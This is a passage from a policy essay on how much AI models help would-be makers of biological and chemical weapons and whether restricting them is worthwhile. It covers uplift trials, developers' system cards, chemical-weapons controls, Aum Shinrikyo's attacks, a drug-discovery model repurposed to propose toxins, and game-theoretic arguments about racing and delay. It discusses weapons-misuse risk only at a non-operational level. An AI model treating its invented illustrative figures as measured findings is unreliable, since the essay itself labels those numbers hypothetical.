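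In some ways the trial was easier than a real attempt at making a weapon. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, they did the tasks separately rather than as one project, and the virus they worked towards is simpler to produce than influenza. In other ways it was harder, because they couldn't ask another person for help or study at home, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

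### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, earlier experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five used only the internet, and five also used o1, an OpenAI model from 2024.

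Three of the five people with the model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Even if the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise about one time in four. After a second attempt, the model group had four successes. The paper reports three successes for the other group, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to two. Staff helped people who got stuck, so the results don't show what anyone could have done alone.

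The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. While designing it, they tried an earlier version of ChatGPT, which often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The later model avoided this but gave such long answers that users lost time reading them. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that people and laboratories vary too much for significance tests to be the right goal, and that researchers should focus on recording where help succeeds or fails. Detailed observation is valuable, but it can't establish the size of an effect, which anyone weighing the drawbacks of a restriction needs to know.

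### Why a fourfold gain and almost no gain can both be right

The Scale AI and Active Site studies both used models from around mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. One study found a large gain and the other found little. That difference must come mainly from the tasks, the participants or the scoring, rather than from better models.

Someone answering a question on a computer can succeed by copying the model's output, but in a laboratory they have to understand the answer, carry it out by hand and work out what went wrong if it fails. This is hard for novices. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write most benchmark questions, in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may accept a wrong answer.

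Time also narrows the gap. People with only the internet can find good instructions eventually, and when an experiment fails, they know to keep looking. Suppose that 20% of people without a model and 80% of people with one find the right instructions for a task in one afternoon, and that after eight weeks the figures are 70% and 90%. If one in ten of those who find the instructions also has the manual skill to follow them, 7% of the first group and 9% of the second will finish the task. The ratio between the groups has fallen from 4 to about 1.3. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a model can greatly help people find instructions and only slightly help them finish the task.

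The more relevant figure depends on who is using the AI. For a beginner working alone, the laboratory trial is much closer to the situation that worries people. For someone who has laboratory skills but lacks knowledge from a neighbouring field, the computer-based result may be more relevant, because they mostly lack information. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts may use AI to bridge such gaps between disciplines. But experts also know better where to look without AI, so we can't assume that they would also become four times as accurate.

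### Experts and the newest models

Most public evidence on how much AI models help experts comes from system cards, the reports in which developers describe their tests of a new model. In April 2026 Anthropic reported trials of Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for difficult virology and catastrophe scenarios. Experts with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for experts with only the internet. The gain was large and statistically significant, but graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

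Anthropic's conclusions became less reassuring over the next few months. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, concluded that the model could not yet help people make novel weapons enough to trigger the company's stricter precautions. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 stated that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare expertise needed for a new one. The company held this view "with some uncertainty".

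The September judgement about people with basic training is stronger than anything a laboratory trial has shown. It may still be correct, since Mythos 5.1 is over a year newer than the models Hong and colleagues tested. But nobody has published a study comparing how well novices do laboratory work with and without a model of this generation, so the judgement is based on written exercises, automated tests and the company's interpretation of them.

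The newest exercises with experts tested Mythos 5.2, which came out in November and is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Tests of Mythos therefore show what the model can do, including help that most customers can't get.

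Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the system card's results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Experts each worked on one of two research scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing their submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 experts said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other. If 16 hours is about two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the experts worked roughly seven times as fast with the model.

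The work was fast but not very practical. No report has yet scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at literature review and computational analysis, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The figures for time saved are also based on opinions, whereas the score difference in the Mythos Preview trial came from comparing people who had the model with people who didn't. The novices at Active Site overestimated or underestimated how much models would help. Experts may judge this better, but nobody has checked.

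Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model hasn't crossed the company's higher threshold, but complains that it's unclear what score would have done so. He compares the steady, modest improvements to slowly boiling a frog, and doubts that these exercises would reveal a dangerous model in advance. The feasibility scores partly support his worry, because although 3 out of 10 is reassuring, nobody has established the score at which danger begins.

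### What the tests leave out

The models in the two laboratory trials are now old. Active Site's participants mostly used models available in June 2025, and got GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Benchmark scores have risen since then, so the 1.4 figure is a better starting point than an estimate for current models. Raising it in line with benchmark scores would be just as wrong, because the trial showed that exam results are a poor predictor of success in the laboratory. Active Site intends to repeat the work and sees room to extend it to people with more training, such as PhD students.

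The most important gap is the lack of trials with trained people. There appears to be no published randomised trial comparing experienced biologists' laboratory work with and without a general-purpose model. Several biosecurity writers believe that partly trained people are likely to benefit first. If so, laboratory researchers have so far measured uplift in the wrong group to get an early warning. A trial with trained people would need participants whose time is expensive, and tasks hard enough to challenge them but safe enough to allow. It is still possible, and it would also show how much AI speeds up legitimate research.

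Tests of a model by itself may also understate how much it could help a skilled user. Chan and colleagues note that a model can do more when other software lets it plan, use specialised tools and act on the results. A novice, though, may struggle to set up such a system.

Developers run many of the most relevant tests on their own products. Anthropic says it did most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, with outside groups testing some versions. Companies have a reason to find a model safe if they want to release it, and a reason to make it sound formidable if they want to look advanced or responsible, so any bias could run in either direction. Amazon's researchers published a result that counted against their company's model, which suggests that companies can report internal tests candidly. Even the Active Site trial got some of its money from the Frontier Model Forum, an association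 of AI companies. The forum had a representative on the trial's advisory board but no authority over its design.

SecureBio objects that companies often decide what outside testers may examine and don't have to act on what the testers find. It wants standard tests, which would at least let readers compare companies' scores. At present, if one developer finds "material" uplift and another finds none, readers can't tell whether the models differ or only the definitions do.

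## How do the chemical risks differ from the biological ones?

AI developers usually apply the same safeguards to chemical and biological weapons, although nearly all public tests have been about biology. The two risks differ in how far the harm can spread and how well existing controls on materials work, and both differences affect what a restriction on AI can achieve.

A chemical agent doesn't reproduce. It harms the people it reaches and then disperses or breaks down, so an attacker who wants to harm twice as many people needs at least about twice as much of it. A contagious pathogen can keep spreading after its release. If each patient infects two others and nobody intervenes, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection and 2,047 cases in all. Some biological weapons are more like chemical ones in this respect. Anthrax hardly ever passes between people, and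 the anthrax letters of 2001 harmed only the people the spores reached.

Large quantities also require money, space, deliveries and usually several people, any of which somebody might notice. A chemical attack may still be more likely to succeed than a biological one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one chemical attempt in ten succeeds and kills 20 people, while one biological attempt in 10,000 succeeds and kills a million. The average chemical attempt then kills two people and the average biological one kills 100. Someone trying to reduce expected deaths would therefore worry more about biology, although police preparing for the next attack could reasonably worry more about chemistry.

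### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known group to have tried both chemical and biological weapons was Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese apocalyptic cult with tens of thousands of followers and several trained scientists. It set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and began with biological weapons, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*. That year members sprayed what they believed was a deadly toxin near American bases, the Imperial Palace and the Japanese parliament, but it was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 they released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained of the smell, but no people were hurt.

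The chemical programme did kill people. In June 1994 the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, one of whom died years later. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, as Zanders recounts in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Most of the injuries were mild. The following month, two men killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a conventional truck bomb, far more than the cult had killed with sarin despite its wealth and determination.

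Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study of the cult for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and his team interviewed former members, some of them on death row. He concluded that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. In his view, growing bacteria takes hands-on skill that people gain only in a laboratory, whereas making chemical weapons is familiar work for a trained chemist (reported in CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and Leighton also found that the cult's rigid hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the weapons programmes but distorted members' judgement of how well they were going.

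Aum's failures with biological weapons support the sceptics who think tacit knowledge is the main barrier, but Aum was a single group working long before AI models could help. Its chemical attacks are poor evidence of what a lone attacker could do, because it had staff, premises and years of funding. The argument that AI could let one person do a team's work is weaker for chemical weapons to the extent that mass harm depends on quantity.

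Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. This counts against Amodei's best objection to his own argument, which was that violent people may lack the patience for a difficult weapon.

### Controlling materials and checking customers

Many precursors of chemical weapons, the ingredients used to make them, are ordinary industrial goods, so governments regulate who makes, buys and exports them rather than banning them outright. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, largely by how much lawful use they have. Chemicals with almost no use outside weapons face strict limits on production and transfer, while those that industry makes in bulk mainly face reporting duties and export rules. More than 40 governments also coordinate their export licences through the Australia Group, an informal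 body.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies report relevant activities to their government, which passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors visit some of the declared plants to check the reports. This system mainly deters governments and companies from diverting chemicals out of lawful production. A small group working in secret doesn't declare itself, so inspectors have no reason to visit. The treaty hinders such a group mostly by requiring governments to pass criminal laws and keep track of dangerous materials.

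Sellers are better placed to notice an individual. Under customer checks, they are expected to establish who a buyer is and whether the order makes sense for the buyer's business, and to refuse or report orders that don't. In February 2025, the OPCW brought experts and companies together in Nairobi to work on "Know Your Customer" guidelines for the chemical trade, as ThreatBeat's *Strengthening chemical security* describes.

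Such checks work much better for rare goods than for common ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a million orders a year include ten from people planning harm, and a check flags 90% of the bad orders and 1% of the good ones. It would flag nine bad orders and about 10,000 good ones, so only about one flagged order in 1,100 would be bad. If the same ten bad orders were among only 1,000, the check would flag nine bad orders and about ten good ones, and investigators could follow up every one. This is why the strictest rules apply to chemicals with few lawful buyers.

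Aum succeeded before the convention came into force in 1997, so its success is little evidence of how well these controls work today. But no one has shown that they would stop a comparable group now. The controls also depend on government funding. In March 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) supported "restoring 241 industry inspections", which implies that the number had fallen. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Anyone who opposes restricting AI models because physical controls exist should want governments to fund those controls.

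### A drug-discovery model as a warning

The most famous demonstration of chemical misuse of AI predates ChatGPT. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited researchers to a conference on how new technology might threaten security (Hendrix, 2022, *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*). The invited researchers included scientists from a small North Carolina drug company whose software proposed new medicines and normally avoided toxic ones. They considered, as a thought experiment, what would happen if someone used the software to look for harmful compounds instead, and then tried it themselves.

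Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* recounts that in six hours the software produced tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Some were related to known chemical weapons, but the researchers synthesized none of them. Fabio Urbina and three co-authors published the result in March 2022 and called for a "wake-up call" in their field, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They concluded that companies using AI to find drugs had given too little thought to how others might misuse it. They proposed better ethics training, controlled access to some models and a way to report concerns to the authorities.

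Critics thought the paper had frightened people about the wrong thing. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and added that the world already has enough of them. Turning a list of molecules into a weapon is also difficult. The software's predictions may be wrong, and even when one is correct, someone still has to make the substance in quantity without being killed by it, and then deliver it. Aum was never held back by a lack of ideas for new poisons, and it used a weapon that chemists had known about for more than half a century.

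This is a good answer to the claim that the experiment showed terrorists could now get chemical weapons from a computer. It is less reassuring about governments, which have the laboratories to test candidates and may want an agent that other countries don't expect. The convention bans even weapons that nobody has made yet, but declarations and export licences rely heavily on lists, which can't name chemicals their drafters haven't thought of.

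### What OPCW has done about AI

OPCW's scientific advisers held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022, and in 2023 they urged the organisation to watch the subject closely. A conference in Morocco in October 2024 drew 190 participants from 46 member states. OPCW then appointed 15 experts to a temporary working group, which met throughout 2025 and published its findings in March as OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

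The experts found that AI tools for planning chemical work can save time and lower some of the technical barriers to illicit production. They also noted that some suppliers do little or nothing to check who is using these tools. Suppliers could verify users' identity and purpose, block requests for prohibited chemicals and test their models for dangerous abilities before release. All three measures resemble what the large AI companies already do, and the working group took them partly from proposals about biology.

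Automated laboratories that customers operate over the internet are another concern. If more chemistry moves to these laboratories, monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give "only a partial picture", so the experts want the laboratories themselves to control access and keep records. This weakens the argument that physical controls will always compensate for capable models. However, such laboratories are still mostly found in advanced research, and each one is a business that can check its customers.

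Eight of the report's 16 recommendations are about how the OPCW should use AI, for example to process declarations and train inspectors. One is to use AI to study chemicals similar to known weapons, so that the OPCW can anticipate threats missing from the present lists. This work would be close to what Urbina and colleagues did, but with a defensive purpose, and the results would need careful protection. Other recommendations include keeping a list of suppliers of AI chemistry tools, warning them about misuse and helping governments recognise its signs.

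None of this is regulation. The OPCW says it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though it could contribute to technical standards. Its members have so far responded mainly by adding expertise. *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany* (2026) welcomed the report and a new AI adviser post. Even an adviser and a list of suppliers put chemistry ahead of biology, which has no comparable inspecting body.

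### What the tests report about chemistry

Public evidence is much thinner on chemical uplift than on biological uplift. No published randomised trial appears to have compared novices doing chemical laboratory work with and without a model, as Active Site's trial did in biology. The working group's discussion of misuse draws on published reviews and expert presentations, and its claims are mostly about what AI "could" or "may" do. Amazon's study of written plans is a partial exception because it treated chemical weapons as a separate category, but nobody in it carried out a plan.

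Developers' system cards tend to give one verdict for both fields. Anthropic's September verdict on Mythos 5.1 covered "chemical and biological risks" together, so a reader can't tell whether its finding about known weapons would have held for chemistry alone. The newest automated test for the company's higher threshold, which concerns new weapons, was a biological design task, according to MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. MCNAIR adds that Anthropic now concentrates on whether models can replace or greatly speed up experts, since it already treats several models as helpful to people with basic training.

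OpenAI also puts biological and chemical risks in a single category. When it launched an agent version of ChatGPT in 2025, it applied the safeguards for "High" capability in that category as a precaution. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, a test that leaves out chemical harm.

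Researchers may have focused on biology because a pandemic could kill far more people than a chemical attack, which is a sensible way to spend a limited budget. Some chemical results may also be secret. But a single conclusion about both risks can mislead readers. It can make the evidence that AI helps with chemical weapons seem stronger than it is, or lead readers to overlook a chemical problem because the biology results are reassuring.

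### Is the case for restricting AI weaker here?

Controls on materials leave fewer attacks for AI restrictions to prevent. Suppose that out of 100 would-be attackers, material controls stop 90 and a model's refusals stop half of the rest. The refusals then prevent five attacks, instead of the 50 they would have prevented without material controls. (These numbers are invented too, and they assume that the two obstacles work independently.) Each prevented attack would also probably have killed fewer people than an epidemic. For both reasons, restricting AI has less benefit for chemistry than for contagious disease.

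The drawbacks can be smaller too, if the restriction is narrow. Only a limited number of laboratories may lawfully make the most tightly controlled chemicals, and their governments already know who they are. A developer could refuse everyone else detailed help with weapons based on these chemicals and inconvenience very few people. The OPCW's inspectors would also need an exception, since the working group wants them to have a secure chatbot that can answer technical questions about chemical production. A filter that blocked toxicity or industrial chemistry in general would affect many more people, because those who make medicines, treat poisoning or run factories safely ask about these subjects every day.

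Training a model to refuse a narrow set of chemical requests is easy to justify, even if it prevents only a few attacks. Delaying or withholding a whole model because of chemical risks alone is much harder to justify, particularly while nobody has published a trial showing how much such a model helps with chemical attacks.

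## Does restraint matter if someone else will act anyway?

If one model refuses to help with a weapon and another answers the same question an hour later, the refusal has achieved nothing. People who make the inevitability argument expect this sooner or later, but for different reasons. Some think a technology this useful will eventually arrive whatever anybody does. Others think a rival will do whatever we refuse to do. Many people who build AI add that anyone who abstains loses the chance to make the technology safer.

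Most of them are arguing against a pause in AI development as a whole. Making a model refuse detailed help with pathogens is a much smaller restriction, so even a sound argument against a pause may not apply to it.

### Who makes the argument

The long-run argument is the oldest. Samuel Butler observed in 1863 that machines were improving faster than people (Borretti, *On Inevitability*, 2026). Effective accelerationists, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, describe technology and markets together as an unstoppable force. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits rejects this kind of determinism in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024) and points out that AI companies have an obvious interest in people believing it. That interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false.

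Politicians tend to prefer the rival argument. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that America would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium on AI development. Amodei wants AI to advance more slowly, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Decker (2026) applies the argument to companies in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI firm Mechanize. He writes that if the leading companies paused, those behind them would catch up, and nobody would have enough of a lead to take expensive precautions.

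The influence argument is Amodei's reason for starting Anthropic. He thinks a careful company at the frontier can show that responsible practices are possible and pressure the rest of the industry to adopt them.

### "Inevitable" needs a date

Borretti objects that "inevitable" covers the whole future of humanity, and almost anything will happen in that time. People therefore go from "this will exist one day" to "we may as well build it now". He suggests adding a number of years, so that a technology is "10-inevitable" if nothing can stop it from arriving within ten years.

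The claim that a technology is coming anyway doesn't show that restrictions are useless if the technology will take time to arrive. Suppose free models are certain to match today's best restricted model in biology within 18 months. A restriction can still keep the capability from most people for up to 18 months, so the question is what that delay is worth. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, reasons this way about AI in general. Its researchers accept that people can't prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but they propose delaying it until 2040 so that the world is ready (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

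Borretti goes further and denies that superintelligence is inevitable even within ten years. He counts only two companies that are really at the frontier, both in the same city, and says they have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. He thinks a government could easily find and regulate them, and he doubts that anything that depends on so few people can be inevitable.

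This argument is much less persuasive for biological misuse. Advancing the frontier takes a fortune, but copying what the best models could do last year costs far less, and a dangerous biological capability may need only last year's model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Borretti's point about concentration is a good reason to think that governments could delay the next large advance, but it gives them little help in containing an ability that several developers already have.

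Some opponents of a pause undermine the long-run argument. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) fears that a pause would frighten investors and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period without funding from which the field would struggle to recover. If that is right, a pause could hold AI back for longer than intended. Someone may reasonably object that a pause would be hard to reverse or that it would be futile, but these objections contradict each other.

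### The scientist who takes the job

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the replaceability argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example is a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the country shouldn't do this research but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he doesn't. Glover notes that the same argument would excuse almost any wrong, since somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer. He still takes it seriously because he thinks we should judge actions by their consequences, and here the consequences seem the same whether or not the scientist takes the job.

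Glover doesn't think the usual retort, "what if everyone did that?", helps. The full description of what the scientist does is "taking a weapons job that an equally good scientist would otherwise take", and if everyone did that, there would be no more weapons research than before.

His argument from side effects is stronger. A scientist who refuses can look for useful research instead, while the person who takes the job probably wasn't choosing work for its social value. A refusal on principle may also influence colleagues a little, whereas an applicant who failed to get the job would do nothing to discredit the field. Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. Companies could abandon AI safeguards in the same way if each one that dropped a safeguard made it harder for the next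 to justify keeping its own.

Side effects don't always decide the question. Glover describes a scientist with no influence, a large family to support and no other prospect of work. On balance, it might be better for this scientist to take the job. Some people would say the scientist should refuse regardless. Glover names this view after Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live like this but thinks the principle can amount to keeping one's hands clean while other people bear the consequences.

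A different excuse is that one's contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal a villager's lunch of 100 beans. Feeling guilty, they come back a week later and each take a single bean from every plate. Each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of one bean. Yet all the lunches are gone. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, or one whole lunch.

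AI developers make a mistake if each dismisses the small risk its own release adds, because these risks add up. Kagan (2011) discusses similar cases, in which harm follows if enough people act but no individual seems to make a difference. He argues that somebody's act usually does tip the balance. Since nobody knows in advance whose it will be, each act carries a small chance of causing a large harm.

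Neither reply answers the scientist, whose work only replaces what somebody else would have done, whereas the bandits' thefts add up. If a 101st bandit were waiting to take any bean the others left, one bandit's decision not to steal would leave the villagers with no more food. We therefore have to ask how fully someone else would make up for the scientist's refusal.

Replaceability is the idea that if one person turns down a job, someone else will do it anyway. It matters in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good efficiently, because it seems to excuse well-paid work in harmful industries. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) gave it as one reason to consider a lucrative but morally controversial career and give the money away. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn replies that people often exaggerate replaceability, since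 many firms hire every qualified person they can find. If one of those people declines, the firm has one fewer employee.

The same applies to would-be attackers whom a model refuses. Suppose that out of 100 such people, 60 find an equally helpful model at once, 30 find one after six months and ten give up. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this section.) The refusal still delays 30 people and stops ten. Others often supply most, but not all, of what one actor withholds, and supply some of it later.

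### Two kinds of race

People often defend the rival argument by comparing AI to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Here, developers A and B can each restrict a dangerous capability or release it. Each cell below lists A's payoff, then B's, and higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
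| A restricts | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restricts, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by restricting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by restricting. A should therefore release in either case, and so should B. They end up with 2 each, although both would have got 3 if both had restricted.

In an assurance game, each side prefers to restrict as long as the other does too. Swapping the 3s and 4s in the payoffs turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

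| Assurance game | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A releases | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by restricting if B restricts, and by releasing if B releases. Mutual restriction and mutual release are both stable, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should restrict if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. In this game, the belief that rivals will release anyway can be self-fulfilling. A company that keeps telling everyone a capability will inevitably spread gives its competitors a reason to release.

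Public statements are weak evidence of which game AI developers are playing. In September 2026, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei and Altman agreed on the need to slow down. Two months later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, 2026). They also argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). But players in both games would call for an agreement, because they prefer mutual restraint to mutual release. The games differ in whether players would keep to the agreement if they could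 safely cheat.

The losses a company accepts are better evidence of its commitment to restraint. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable model in September, at a real competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks. But OpenAI's pause followed a series of safety incidents, and a short delay shows only that a company will accept a small loss.

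The payoffs also depend on what developers restrict. A company that slows down in general may lose customers to one that doesn't, but it loses far fewer by refusing to guide anonymous beginners towards a weapon. Neither America nor China gains if the other's citizens can start an epidemic. ChinaTechNews' *The Complex Landscape of AI Development* (2026) cites an expert who says, similarly, that people support curbing AI-enabled biological weapons but that slowing AI as a whole looks zero-sum. The assurance game is therefore probably the better model for narrow biological restrictions. Developers are still tempted to release, though, because a clumsy filter drives honest biologists to a more permissive competitor.

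Real races also have more than two players. If ten developers each have a 90% chance of restricting a capability, and decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is about 35%. One open release could be enough to undermine the other developers' restrictions. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a general slowdown could be harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties.

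One way to start is with a restriction that lapses if nobody follows, which Irving (2026) defends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A company would stop work on new capabilities, move its staff to safety research and products, and resume training if its rivals carried on. It would therefore risk a temporary loss rather than a permanent one. Irving warns that this conditional pause isn't simply easier to sell than an unconditional one, because the company has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others are responding, and companies seldom act on such evidence. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes a similar approach for countries. America would pause first, negotiate with China, and resume as slowly as it safely could if the talks failed.

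### Does abstaining cost influence?

Amodei's evidence for the influence argument comes from recruitment. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that a leading company has the most influence but also speeds up the field by being ahead. Whether its influence outweighs the acceleration is very hard to measure, and the people with the best information work for the company.

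Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a more basic objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes asking safety-minded companies to stop unilaterally. Alexander's fallback plan is for these companies to build up a lead, pause together just before AI becomes really dangerous, and use the remaining time to make it safe. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as the cruder demand that America must win. Both assume that "we are the good guys", but any competitor can assume that about itself, and if they all do, each has a reason to speed up.

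In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander answers that he would most like governments and companies to agree on a mutual pause, and would next prefer a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He therefore doesn't want a race for its own sake, but his rivals could still use the same reasoning to justify racing.

Abstaining can also increase a country's influence. Discussing America's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons, the biologist Matthew Meselson told PBS that "the only way to outlaw something is to not do it yourself". He accepted that some countries went ahead anyway, but thought America would have been in no position to ask them to stop if it had kept its own programme. AI companies that call for rules while building AI have a similar credibility problem. ChinaTechNews' *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody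 stopping* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser told them they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous.

The influence argument is a poor reason to leave AI unrestricted, even if it is a good reason to build AI. Amodei writes that whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer chooses. If safeguards made no difference, a careful company would have nothing worth teaching its rivals. A company can also refuse dangerous biological requests without giving up its lead. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is among the most capable models on the market despite its biology safeguards.

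### What a delay is worth

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies signed a letter saying that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that early calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time.

Suppose that once anybody can use a dangerous capability, the expected number of attacks is 0.02 a year, roughly a 2% annual risk. Defences such as better vaccines and disease detection will be ready in five years and will cut this rate to 0.005. If the capability becomes public today, the world faces the higher rate for five years, or 0.1 expected attacks. If a restriction holds the capability back for 1.5 years, the world faces that rate for 3.5 years, or 0.07 expected attacks. The delay prevents 0.03 expected attacks, or 3,000 expected deaths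 if an attack would kill 100,000 people.

The restriction may also hinder the people building the defences, who can use the same models. Each extra year that they need is a year at 0.02 instead of 0.005, which adds 0.015 expected attacks. If the restriction postpones the defences by *s* years, its net benefit is

0.03 − 0.015*s*

Delaying defenders' work by one year halves the restriction's benefit, and a two-year delay eliminates it. With any longer delay, the restriction causes more attacks than it prevents. Its effect on defenders is therefore as important as its effect on attackers. Developers can reduce the delay to defenders with trusted access, which gives sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked.

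The example so far assumes that the five years of building defences start today, whether or not the capability is public. But governments may not pay for defences until the threat is obvious, in which case the five years start only when the capability spreads. A delay then postpones the five years at the higher rate of attacks without shortening them. Over any fixed period long enough to include the delay and those five years, it replaces 1.5 years at the later, lower rate with 1.5 years of no risk, which removes only 0.0075 expected attacks. Three-quarters of the benefit in the original example came from preparing while the restriction held.

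A restriction can also cause a delay that differs from its own length. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own AI research. Using a forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted, by 37 days. Those delays are longer than the waits, but far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Attackers can do the same if a restriction covers only the newest model and the one before it is nearly as helpful.

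### When the argument succeeds

The inevitability argument succeeds when the restriction has large drawbacks, defenders gain nothing from the extra time, and the diffusion lag (the time before anyone can use an equally capable model) is close to zero. If the lag is two weeks, then with the same invented risks, a restriction prevents about 0.0008 expected attacks, or 77 expected deaths, when defenders are already at work. If they won't start until the capability spreads, it prevents about 19 expected deaths. A restriction that delayed a useful new drug could easily cause more deaths than that.

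If there is no lag, and people can already download a model that answers a question well, refusing to answer it elsewhere mostly inconveniences honest users. A developer might still refuse for Solzhenitsyn's reason, or to avoid starting one of Glover's spirals, but it shouldn't claim to be preventing many attacks.

One of these conditions alone is usually not enough. A restriction with almost no drawbacks is worth having even for a few weeks, and one with serious drawbacks may be worth having if it lasts for years and defenders use that time well. The argument that someone else will act anyway is therefore strongest against broad restrictions on abilities that others are about to match, and weakest against narrow refusals that few honest users would notice.

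## Do open-weight and foreign models defeat restrictions?

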